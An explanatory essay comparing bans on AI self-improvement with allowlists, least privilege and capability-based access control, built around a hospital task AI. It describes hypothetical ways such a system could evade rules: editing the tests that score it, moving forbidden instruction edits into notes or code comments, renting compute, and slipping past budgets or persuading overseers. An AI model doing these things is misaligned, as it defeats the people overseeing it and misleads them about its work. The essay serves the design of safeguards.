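# Allowlists, least privilege and capability-based security as alternatives to banning self-improvement

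## What a ban on self-improvement and a list of permissions each mean

In AI, self-improvement means that a system increases its own abilities. It might do this by changing its weights (the numbers set by training), code, instructions, stored memory or tools. One way to keep an AI system within bounds is to forbid all of this.

Computer security offers an alternative to a ban. Since the 1960s, engineers have controlled programs by listing what each one may do and refusing everything else. An AI system controlled this way needs no specific rule against self-improvement. Its designers let it read certain files, run a certain test and use a set number of hours of processor time, and any other request fails. The choice between a ban and a list of permissions matters most for a system with one limited job, because only then can anyone say in advance what the job requires.

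### Bounded jobs and bounded powers

A *task system* is an AI system that should finish a bounded job and then stop. The idea has a history in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the breadth of human thought) that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort. The entry contrasts it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a Sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. A Sovereign always has a use for more power and would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas a task system has no use for more power than its job requires.

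So designers can, in principle, limit a task system's power to what its task requires. But according to Arbital's entry, a task AGI would not automatically refrain from self-improvement, and limiting it depends on solving the safety problems that come with the attempt. The entry also describes a subtype, the "known-algorithm" AI, which is about as close as this older literature comes to a ban on self-improvement. Such an AI modifies itself very weakly or not at all, so its builders still mostly know how it works.

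A bounded goal does not by itself limit how a system pursues it. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an order to "paint all the cars on Earth pink". A system could satisfy it by painting everything pink, to be sure of covering anything that might be a car, or by building another AI that paints the cars and then keeps acting. The problem remains even for an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of "good enough". If the task is to paint one car pink, such an agent could accept a plan to paint the car and stop, but it could also accept a plan to rewrite itself as something that tries as hard as possible and then paint the car.

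Yudkowsky proposed that the system should not *want* to improve itself, or to control resources, beyond what the painting requires, and that it should ask the user before developing new technology or taking on resources that the job does need. How to build a system with such modest wants was and still is a research problem. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in comments on the same page that it made more sense to have the system learn from human judgments which side effects to avoid than to solve each of these problems separately by hand. A permission list avoids part of this dispute, because the software that runs the system can deny it a second server whether or not it wants one.

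### The hospital's appointment program

The discussion uses one example throughout. A hospital's staff book appointments with a program that takes 12 seconds to respond. The hospital asks an AI system to cut that to 2 seconds within three days, using no more than 40 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is one processor core working for one hour). The system consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and stores its memory.

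The system should stop once the program responds in 2 seconds, because reaching half a second has no added value. Its budget of 40 CPU-hours over three days is a little over half of what a single core could deliver running continuously. That is far too little to train a new language model, but plenty for a system to rewrite its own instructions or build itself a better tool.

There are reasons why it might. The program may be slow because of one badly written database query, and the quickest way to find the query may be to watch the program run on real patient records. The system may keep making a mistake that it could avoid by editing its instructions. Renting a bigger machine might get through the tests sooner. Of these three shortcuts, only editing the instructions is plainly self-improvement, and the hospital may well object more to using patient records.

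### Forbidding one thing, or permitting a few

A *denylist* lets a program take every action except those on the list. A ban on self-improvement is a denylist with one entry. An *allowlist* permits only what is on the list. Each of its entries, called a *grant*, specifies a resource, the actions the program may take on it, and any limit on amount or time.

Parents who set up a child's phone face the same choice. They can block the numbers they know to be trouble, or they can allow calls only from family, the school and a few friends. The choice may make no difference on the first day. But when a stranger calls from a new number, the phone with blocked numbers rings and the phone with approved numbers stays silent. The second phone also stays silent when the new football coach calls, until a parent adds his number.

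The hospital is in the same position as the parents. If its only rule is the ban on self-improvement, the system can reach the patient records and the rented machine unless somebody remembered to block them. An allowlist keeps both out of reach even if nobody thought of them. Allowlists typically fail by leaving out something the system needs. The staff may forget that it has to read the database's configuration, for example, and the work stalls until someone notices.

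Stalled work is the better failure, for reasons Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles for computer security, which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is *fail-safe defaults*, which means basing access decisions on permission, so that the default is no access. A faulty mechanism that works by giving permission tends to fail by refusing access, which users quickly report, whereas one that works by excluding tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They added that designers of a large system will think about some objects less carefully than they should, and that refusing access by default is safer for those objects. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the default with a shop's emergency exit,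 which nobody can enter from the street and people inside may use only in an emergency.

The principle of least privilege favours an allowlist, but someone has to work out what the job needs before it starts, and that can be difficult when an AI system is doing the job.

### How much to permit, and when to check

Two more of the eight principles apply directly to AI systems. *Least privilege* means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and partly because it leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. An allowlist can easily violate least privilege, for example by permitting the hospital's system to read every file on the server.

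*Complete mediation* requires the computer to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because permissions may have changed. If the software checked the system's access to a file on Monday and keeps relying on that result, the system can still open the file after the hospital withdraws access on Tuesday.

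Both principles predate AI agents by decades, and the idea of guarding against programs rather than people is nearly as old. In *Protection* (1971), Lampson observed that engineers first built these mechanisms to stop one user's malice or error from harming other users, and that the reasons are just as strong if "user" is replaced with "program". A large part of his concern was bugs. The case for least privilege doesn't depend on the program being hostile, so it also applies to an AI system that is merely mistaken about what the hospital would accept.

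A list of permissions for an AI agent can't be written as early as one for an ordinary app. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions beforehand, and a reviewer can check the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets its task as a sentence. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent that works through a web browser to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to report that the job is done. Least privilege then means that the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that list before the user gave the instruction. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue,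 the list has to change again, after the agent has already read text that an outsider may have planted.

The hospital can write its list of permissions more easily because it knows the job three days ahead and the job does not change. Task systems have this advantage over general assistants, which is part of why a list of permissions is worth comparing with a ban for task systems in particular.

Christodorescu and colleagues also explain why the model should not do the checking itself. Training a model never to do something makes it likely to comply, but the likelihood varies with the input. If a checker refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1 per cent. The check therefore belongs in an *enforcement point*, a component outside the model that compares each request with the grants and always gives the same answer to the same request. Even a well-designed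 allowlist is weak if it is enforced only by a sentence in the model's instructions.

### The access matrix

Lampson also introduced the *access matrix*, the standard way to draw these permissions. It is a table with a row for each program (strictly, for each "domain", a context with its own set of powers) and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the actions the program may take on the resource. A small matrix for the hospital might look like this.

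| | Working copy of the program's code | Test records (invented patients) | Real patient records | Task system's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task system | read, write | read | | |
| Test runner | read, run | read, write | | |
| Live appointment program | | | read, write | |
| Staff settings tool | | | | read, write |

An empty cell means that the request fails. The task system's cell under real patient records is empty, so the system cannot take the shortcut through those records. Its cell under its own instructions is also empty, so it cannot open that file and rewrite it, and the hospital never had to decide whether a rewrite would count as self-improvement. But the system can still write a clever script into the working copy of the code, where it has write permission.

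Real matrices are mostly empty, so computers rarely store them whole. They can store each column with its resource. The column for the patient records is then an *access control list* with one entry, which lets the live appointment program read and write them. Computers can instead store each row with its program. The task system then has its own short list, which lets it read and write the code and read the test records. Each entry in that list is a *capability*.

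Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced capabilities in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each running computation had a list, and each entry on the list pointed to one object and set out the permitted actions. For a block of memory, these might be reading it, running it as a program, or reading, running and writing to it. The computation could reach only the objects its list pointed to.

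Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. They also showed how a machine can prevent forgery by adding one bit to every word of memory, which marks the word as a capability or as ordinary data. Only a special instruction can switch the bit on, and every ordinary instruction that writes to the word switches it off. A program can therefore store and copy its capabilities but cannot forge one. From here on, "capability" means an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways.

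*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capabilities are not just two ways of storing the same table of permissions. They look equivalent if the table is treated as fixed, but a security system also needs rules for how the cells may change, and the two designs have different rules. With access control lists, whoever may edit a resource's list can generally change the permissions for that resource. With capabilities, each program manages the entries in its own list and can pass them on, subject to separate rules.

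Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how a program requests access. With an access control list, a program refers to a file by a name that anyone can use, and the computer separately checks whether that program may access it. A capability both identifies the file and grants access to it, so a program without a capability for the patient records has no working way to refer to them.

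The most important practical difference for the hospital is who counts as a requester. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated each running program as a separate requester. In practice the lists named user accounts. If a hospital programmer starts the task system from her own account, an ordinary access control list will let it open whatever she can open, because it checks only the account. To get the matrix above, the hospital has to give the task system its own row. It can do that with a special account and careful lists, or with capabilities, which normally give each running program its own row.

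### Two meanings of "capability"

In AI writing, "capability" nearly always means something a system is able to do. "Dangerous capabilities" include skill at breaking into computers, and a "capability evaluation" is a test of skill. In computer security, a capability is a right that one program can hand to another. The two meanings cause confusion in discussions of AI agents, where "limiting a system's capabilities" could mean making it less skilled or giving it fewer rights.

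From here on, *ability* means what an AI system can accomplish, and *capability* keeps its security meaning except in quotations and titles. The hospital's system may well have the ability to write a query that retrieves every patient's history in a second. Without a capability for the patient records, or some other permission to reach them, it can't run that query on them. A permission list leaves the ability unchanged, partly because abilities are hard to remove one by one. A ban on self-improvement restricts ability, so whoever enforces it has to be able to tell when ability has increased.

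## Writing the rule as a ban on self-improvement

The hospital's ban could read, "The system must not raise its own ability by changing its weights, code, instructions, memory or tools." Someone then has to decide whether each act breaks the rule, which requires knowing what belongs to the system and what counts as raising its ability. Researchers have not agreed on either.

### What counts as self-improvement

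*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. *Self-modification* alters the program without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. *Self-improvement* makes the program better at its work, often by tuning it to its users and surroundings, but the gains soon shrink. *Recursive self-improvement* makes each version of the program better than the last at improving itself.

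His example of shrinking gains is a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. In 2015 he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

Since then researchers have built many systems that revise their own work or code, and the term "self-improvement" has become loose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that it could mean anything from a model correcting its draft to an agent rewriting the software it runs on. The survey's own definition covers a system that helps produce a better version of itself *or of its own outputs*, where an evaluator, such as a set of tests or a human rater, defines "better". If the hospital adopted that definition, its ban would stop the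 system from correcting its first attempt at the slow code.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement are narrower. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as an agent modifying itself, keeping the changes, and using the changed system both for later tasks and for further changes to itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

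Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group of experts at an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon found that it also needed a clearer definition of the term. It was unclear whether the term covered cases where people still carried out some of the steps in creating the next model, which already seemed to be happening, or cases where AI did everything except supply the hardware and approve each step.

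### Eight acts under the draft ban

Suppose the hospital's system does the eight things below over its three days. The last column is a guess at what the hospital would want.

| Act | Under the draft ban | What the hospital would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrites the slow code | Allowed | Allow |
| 2. Writes a helper script that times each database query | Unclear | Allow |
| 3. Saves notes for later runs | Forbidden if the notes help | Allow |
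| 4. Edits its own instructions | Forbidden if the edit helps | Refuse, or ask first |
| 5. Trains a small model to predict slow queries | Unclear | Allow within the 40 CPU-hours |
| 6. Hands work to a second AI | Unclear | Depends on the second AI |
| 7. Changes the tests that score it | Allowed | Refuse |
| 8. Rents more computing time | Allowed | Refuse |

The helper script, the small model and the second AI are unclear cases because the draft forbids changes to the system's tools without defining what counts as one of its tools. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* treats tools, memory, reusable skills and executable code as parts of the harness, so a script that the system keeps and reuses would be part of the harness. A script that the system runs once and deletes is harder to classify.

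The small model has its own weights, so training it doesn't change the system's weights, but once trained it is a tool like the script. Current systems can easily do this sort of thing. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could in its current environment, and after that single prompt it trained a small one from scratch. The new model was far less capable than the system that trained it.

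If the system hands work to a second AI, the system itself doesn't change, but the two may do better together than either would alone. Yampolskiy counted collaboration between several artificial systems as a possible form of *indirect* recursive improvement.

Taken literally, the draft forbids a system from keeping useful notes. Yampolskiy argued that any external memory a system can write to becomes part of the system, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that improve by reorganising such memory while the model itself stays unchanged. But a system that can't record which queries it has checked will check them again.

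A system editing its own instructions looks like the clearest breach, and Chen and colleagues regard such harness changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. But the draft applies only if the edit raises the system's ability, which can be hard to tell. An instruction to check every query twice would make the system more careful but also slower. Yampolskiy argued that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. He asked how anyone would rank two programs if one was better at chess and the other at poker.

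Changing the tests could hurt the hospital more than any other change in the table. A test might book an appointment for an invented patient in a copy of the database and time the response. If the system cuts that copy down to ten rows, the program passes in well under 2 seconds while staff still wait 12. The system's ability has not risen, so the draft does not apply. This is where Chen and colleagues draw their main dividing line, between improvement against a fixed outside standard and open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. If the hospital also relies on those tests to judge whether the system's ability has risen, a system that can change them can hide a breach of the ban.

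Renting a bigger machine does not change the system's weights, code, instructions, memory or tools. Yampolskiy did not count such purchases as recursive self-improvement. To qualify, a system would have to engineer a faster type of memory, for example, rather than buy more of the type it already uses. The hospital's limit of 40 CPU-hours rules out the rental even without a ban on self-improvement.

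The hospital could ban only recursive self-improvement. That ban would allow notes about the database but not notes about how to write better instructions, and somebody would have to read the notes to tell which was which. The narrower ban would still let the system rent machines.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Another option is to lengthen the ban each time the system does something unwelcome. Suppose the hospital forbids edits to the instructions file. The system may put the same advice in its notes, which it reads at the start of every run. If the hospital forbids that too, the system can put the advice in a comment at the top of the program's code, or in a helper script that prints it. Each of these has nearly the same effect as the original edit.

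Alignment researchers call this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If a rule blocks a system's best way of reaching a goal, the next best way is often the most similar one that the rule does not cover. In the standard example, a system has the goal of making people happy. Its designers forbid it from giving people heroin, so it finds another drug with much the same effect. This can happen without ill will, because whatever made the forbidden act score well against the goal tends to make similar acts score well too.

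The argument depends on three conditions:

- The system is searching for means to an end, so blocking one leads it to others.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe everything that resembles the forbidden act. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check all the others.
- The system has no complete specification of what people want. Chess programs do have one for winning, so their designers don't need an endless series of prohibitions to tell them what a win is.

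The hospital's system meets the first two conditions, because it is looking for ways to speed up a program on a computer where it can store a piece of advice in countless places. It meets the third only in part. "Responds in 2 seconds" is about as exact a goal as checkmate, but nobody has written down everything the hospital wants left alone along the way, and probably nobody could. So the system needs little correction about its goal, but a ban added to that goal is likely to need repeated correction.

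Much of the evidence for the argument comes from analogies. When lawmakers outlaw a profitable practice, firms often move to a close substitute that is still legal. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, gave the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed, Eurisko found nearby strategies that the new rules allowed. The problem led Yudkowsky to prefer systems that act only within permitted categories.

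### Learning the rule behind the prohibitions

Armstrong asked whether a system could learn what a series of prohibitions has in common. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one, and when blue vases are forbidden too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong wanted the robot to treat these "patches" as examples and conclude that it should not break any vases.

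He hoped the method might generalize much further, so that a robot given patches such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether a manageable number of patches could teach the system most of the others people would want, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the person who writes them.

One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to settle on the simplest pattern that fits their training data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. A reply pointed out that this helps only if the pattern people want is the simpler one. If a person rewards the system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest pattern. Another commenter thought the example artificial, since a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase does not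 conclude that he may break vases of other colours. Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the essay.

A current language model is in some ways closer to the child than to the robot. If told not to edit its instructions, it could probably work out that writing the same changes in a notes file would defeat the purpose of the rule. But it might still write them there, and the hospital would be relying on the model's training alone to prevent that.

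### A system designed without self-improvement

Builders can also leave self-improvement out of the design. The standard proposal is the "known-algorithm" AI described earlier, whose full name is *known-algorithm non-self-improving* AI. It may get its power from a very large computing cluster instead of from changes to itself, and people monitor it continuously. This design should make several problems much simpler, such as limiting the AI's dangerous abilities or ensuring that it would keep its goals through a rewrite.

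The main drawback is losing whatever ability self-improvement would have added. Nobody knows how much that is, or how early in development it would matter, so a developer who accepts the limit may fall behind one who does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, gave this as one reason for not confining its research to designs with this limit. The hospital can largely ignore this drawback because it is not competing with anyone.

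A second difficulty affects the hospital directly. People cannot edit their own brains, but they were dissatisfied with how they did arithmetic, so they invented calculators. This changed how they thought about arithmetic, much as if they had changed the brain itself. A known-algorithm system that would do better by thinking differently might likewise build what it lacks from whatever is around it. The system's builders would need to supervise it constantly, and might still miss some cases.

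The helper script does for the hospital's system what a calculator does for a person. If the model is bad at estimating how long a query will take, it can write a script that measures the time, and its poor estimates no longer matter. It can do this even if the hospital has frozen its weights and confirmed that the file has not changed.

### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) raised a broader objection to treating self-improvement as the danger. AI gets better through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, progress in AI can speed up further progress without any one system changing itself. Drexler wrote that this process has no "locus" of self-improvement.

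He described how a system could gain abilities this way. Developers pool data from many running copies of the system. A separate development service uses the data to build an upgraded version, which the developers test and release. No copy has modified itself, so a ban like the hospital's would not apply, but users still get a more capable system.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. But Anthropic is measuring its own product, and lines of code measure quantity better than quality.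 People also still choose most of the goals.

Anthropic also tests its models on a task like the hospital's, rewriting slow code until it is fast. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the largest speedup that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. Speeding up code that books appointments gives a shorter wait, while speeding up code that trains AI models may help to build the system's successor, though the system has not altered itself in either case.

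Drexler also thought that developers would have very little incentive to build self-transforming agents, because automated research would give them the same benefits. That prediction looks weaker now, at least for modest kinds of self-change. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists recent agents that rewrite their own code, workflow, tools or weights. His main objection is still a strong argument against relying on a ban to limit AI progress as a whole, but it matters less to a hospital with one system to control. Drexler also held that a deployed application need not contain the machinery for developing AI, which is a good reason to leave that machinery out.

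### What speaks for a ban

A ban has the advantage of fitting in one sentence, so a contractor, a night-shift manager and a judge can all remember it. It also makes clear what the hospital is worried about, which someone might never guess from a list of files and permitted actions.

The ban also covers methods that nobody thought of. The hospital's system needs permission to write to the working copy of the program's code. If it leaves advice there for its next run, it has used only the access it was given, so an allowlist would not block it. The ban applies to that advice wherever the system puts it, as long as someone notices it. A system that understands the purpose of the rule could also apply it to cases its designers never imagined, which is what Armstrong hoped for.

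Lawmakers have another reason to prefer a ban, since they can't write a list of permitted actions for every project at every developer. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a slower pace instead. His outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Drexler's objection has less force against that proposal, because the proposal restricts what a company does with a model, whether or not the model changes itself.

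### The Beijing red line

The best-known ban of this kind already has an exception. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Scientists agreed on the statement at the International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories include the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

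This wording settles some of the hospital's unclear cases. The small model that predicts slow queries falls outside the rule because it is far less capable than the system. The rule applies if the second AI is a copy the system makes of itself, but probably not if it is another company's existing model, since the system has then neither copied nor created anything. Changing the tests and renting computing time remain outside the rule.

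The phrase "be able to" also means that a developer cannot meet the rule just by telling a system not to improve itself. The signatories wanted developers to show convincingly, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not break the rule.

The approval clause brings the red line close to an allowlist, because self-improvement is off by default and a person can permit it. But the statement does not specify who may approve a change, how long the approval lasts, or whether approval for one change also covers the changes that follow from it.

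Those gaps matter more as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic's engineers direct Claude and review its code, so the company could fairly claim that its use of Claude in AI development has human approval and assistance. But Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. Conitzer worries that people may lose track of what a system is doing and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label.

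A tired programmer at the hospital who clicks "approve" on every edit to the system's instructions gives explicit human approval each time. To make that approval meaningful, the hospital would have to write down which changes she may approve and for how long, and each line would look much like a grant.

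## Writing the rule as a list of permitted tools, resources and actions

The hospital can write an allowlist without defining self-improvement, but it has to decide how specific each grant should be. A grant can cover a whole tool, the use of that tool on certain resources, or only some actions on those resources. It can also cap the amount of anything the system uses.

### Four levels of detail

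The hospital's system needs a tool for querying a database. The table shows four ways to grant this access, each narrower than the one above it.

| Level | Grant | What it newly shuts out | What the hospital needs in order to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | Use the database tool | Email, the web and every other tool | A list of the installed tools |
| Resource | Use it on the copy with invented patients | Real patient records | Knowledge of which databases the tool can reach |
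| Action | Only read from that copy | Changing or deleting appointments | Knowledge of how the tool handles each kind of request |
| Amount | Read for at most 2 CPU-hours | A query that ties up the machine all night | A meter that adds up all the requests |

Allowing a whole tool works well if the tool does one thing, like a calculator. It works badly for a command line, because a program can use it to start almost any other program, so that one entry on the list permits most of what the computer can do.

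Naming the resource helps, as long as whoever writes the grant knows what is stored where. Suppose the hospital lets the system write to one *branch* of the code, a separate line of changes that reaches the live program only when an engineer merges it. If the tests are on the same branch, the system can edit them too. Limiting the grant to the folder of program code on that branch prevents this.

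Limits on actions often depend on a request's *arguments*, the details a program fills in when it uses a tool, such as the recipient of an email or the text of a database query. A recipient is easy to check, but a query is harder because it can be long and mix reading with writing, so the hospital would do better to give the tool a read-only database account.

Caps on amounts are easy to write down but take more bookkeeping to enforce than lists of files. An enforcement point can usually check whether a file is on the list from a single request. To enforce a cap, it has to keep track of all earlier requests, or the system could make a hundred requests for one CPU-hour each and have every one approved.

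Finer grants also take more engineering. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains that an agent running on its service has a "role" whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. To narrow them, the agent's software can request separate temporary credentials for each tool, with extra restrictions. The agent still starts with the wider role, so the restrictions depend on that software working correctly.

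Many builders put off writing this list. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building Not Security for AI Buildings*, a practitioner admits to starting with full administrator access and narrowing it later. The article welcomes an AWS tool that reads a builder's code and drafts the permissions, though AWS warns that the tool prioritises working code over minimal permissions.

### Eight grants for the hospital's system

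The list below is a first draft covering everything outside the system. The system's own weights, instructions and memory need separate entries. The *repository* stores the program's code and its history. A *compiler* turns code into a program the machine can run, and a *profiler* measures which parts of a running program take the most time.

| Grant | Resource | Permitted action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
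| 1 | Repository | Read | |
| 2 | Program code on one branch | Write | |
| 3 | Compiler | Run | Counts towards grant 7 |
| 4 | Tests | Run | Counts towards grant 7 |
| 5 | Profiler | Run | Counts towards grant 7 |
| 6 | Copy of the appointments database, with invented patients | Query | Reading only |
| 7 | Processor time | Use | 40 CPU-hours within three days |
| 8 | Messages to the hospital's engineer | Send | One report |

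Rewriting the slow code needs only grants 1 and 2, so the system may do it. Renting a bigger machine would need a connection to a rental company and a way to pay, and the list contains neither, so the request fails. Neither decision requires anyone to judge whether the act is self-improvement. The draft ban allowed both acts, though the hospital would want to refuse the rental.

The cap in grant 7 alone could not have stopped the rental. The hospital's meter counts processor time on the hospital's machine, so it would miss work the system did elsewhere. The cap works because no other grant lets the system reach another computer.

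It is harder to decide whether the list permits training a small model to predict slow queries. Grant 2 lets the system write the training program, but whether the system can run it depends on what "run" means in grants 3 to 5. If "run" covers only the compiler, the tests and the profiler themselves, the system can't start the training program. But a profiler works by running another program and timing it, so unless someone has limited which programs the profiler may run, the system can train the model by profiling the training program.

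The hospital would probably accept the small model if it stayed within the 40 CPU-hours. It could add a ninth grant to run programs that the system wrote, although that would permit far more than one small model. Or it could limit the profiler to the appointment program and do without the model. Either choice also settles whether the system may run a helper script that times database queries. Under the ban, the hospital had to decide whether a separate model was part of the system, which is a much vaguer question than which programs may run.

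### What a fixed budget changes

*The advantage of not being open-ended*, a 2018 essay, contains an argument that supports Grant 7. A woodcutter with a dull axe has to decide how long to sharpen it before he starts cutting. If he has ten trees to fell, he should keep sharpening until another minute would save only six seconds per tree, since that adds up to the minute he spent. If he has one tree and the sharpener is a long way off, he should probably start cutting.

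The hospital's system faces the same choice. Suppose that testing one version of the booking code takes 1 CPU-hour, and that the system could spend 8 CPU-hours building a tool that halves this. Testing *n* versions takes *n* CPU-hours without the tool and 8 + *n*/2 with it, so the tool is worth building only if the system expects to test more than 16 versions. Building it would raise the total from 10 CPU-hours to 13 for 10 versions, but cut it from 30 to 23 for 30 versions.

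The system can't use more than 40 CPU-hours, whether someone calls building the tool self-improvement or just part of the job.

The essay adds an approval step. In its example, a program that can improve other programs has a combined budget of 10 million processor cycles for improving itself and a chess program. (That is a few thousandths of a second on a modern processor, so the numbers are only illustrative.) It first gets 10,000 cycles to propose how to divide the budget, then waits for approval. If it were simply told to improve the chess program as much as it could, it might work mostly on itself first and keep revising its plan until nobody could predict what it would do next.

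A single decision about how to divide a fixed amount is much easier to check, even for people or programs less able than the system. The hospital's system might propose 8 CPU-hours for the tool, 25 for testing versions and 7 in reserve, and an engineer could review that in a few minutes. Under the essay's proposal, reviewers would also watch for the system sending work to another computer and counting the returned result as "data".

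The argument holds only if the same limited resource constrains both the job and the self-improvement, and the hospital meets this condition only in part. Building a tool uses a lot of processor time, but adding a sentence to a file of instructions uses almost none and might change the system's behaviour more. The language model may also run on another company's machines, in which case its reasoning doesn't use any of the 40 CPU-hours. The hospital would then need a separate cap on its use of the model.

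A commenter on the essay argued that if there is no upper limit on how good a chess program can be, an AI told to improve one can always use more resources. The AI may then look for ways around its budget, such as building a successor on another computer, exploiting a bug or persuading someone to change the rules, and people can only hope that it fails. The commenter proposed giving the AI goals that need only limited resources. The essay's own chess example doesn't meet that standard, because the AI is supposed to make the chess program as good as the budget allows.

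The task-directed AGI in Arbital's entry already has goals of this kind, and so does the hospital's system, which has no use for a 41st CPU-hour once the program responds in 2 seconds. But if it has used 39 CPU-hours and the program still takes 3 seconds, it does have a use for more. A bounded goal removes the incentive to get around the budget only once the system has reached the goal, so the hospital still has to enforce the cap.

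### The alignment case for permitted categories

Yudkowsky's answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem was to keep an AI within permitted categories, which is more practical when its job is bounded. In *Limited AGI* (2017), he pointed out that the builders of a task system can aim for "don't run the search" instead of trying to ensure that the search returns the right answer. For the hospital, keeping the system from ever querying the patient records is easier than making sure it always queries them properly.

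He also warned that good limits are harder to design than they look, because an artificial general intelligence would not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its builders could set to different levels. Grants avoid this difficulty because they limit access to the hospital's databases, which are already separate, rather than the system's skill at querying them.

He proposed drawing the permitted categories as *conservative concepts*, which are fairly simple but include as few things as possible. Suppose someone has approved the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, and rejected 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it includes minus 1 and some enormous numbers that look nothing like the approved ones. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it just lists the examples.

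The person writing grant 2 faces a similar choice. Permission to write anywhere in the repository is like "all odd numbers". Permission to write only to the four files that engineers changed in earlier repairs is like the list of four numbers. With that permission, the system would get stuck if the slow query were in a fifth file. Permission to write to the folder of program code on one branch is in between.

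*Conservative concept* illustrates the benefit with burritos. An AI that has seen five good burritos should be able to make a sixth that differs from all of them. If it learns only the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, people have to think of every poison and show it an example. An AI that has learned to avoid botulinum may still use ricin. A narrow category based on the good burritos may exclude poisons that nobody thought of, because none of those burritos contained any.

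The idea extends to plans. An AI that plans conservatively would make a burrito the way people usually do, by buying ingredients and cooking them, and would not build tiny machines to assemble one. If the unusual method had clear advantages, the AI could flag that step and ask the user. Similarly, when the hospital's harness refuses a request outside the system's grants, it could send the engineer a question.

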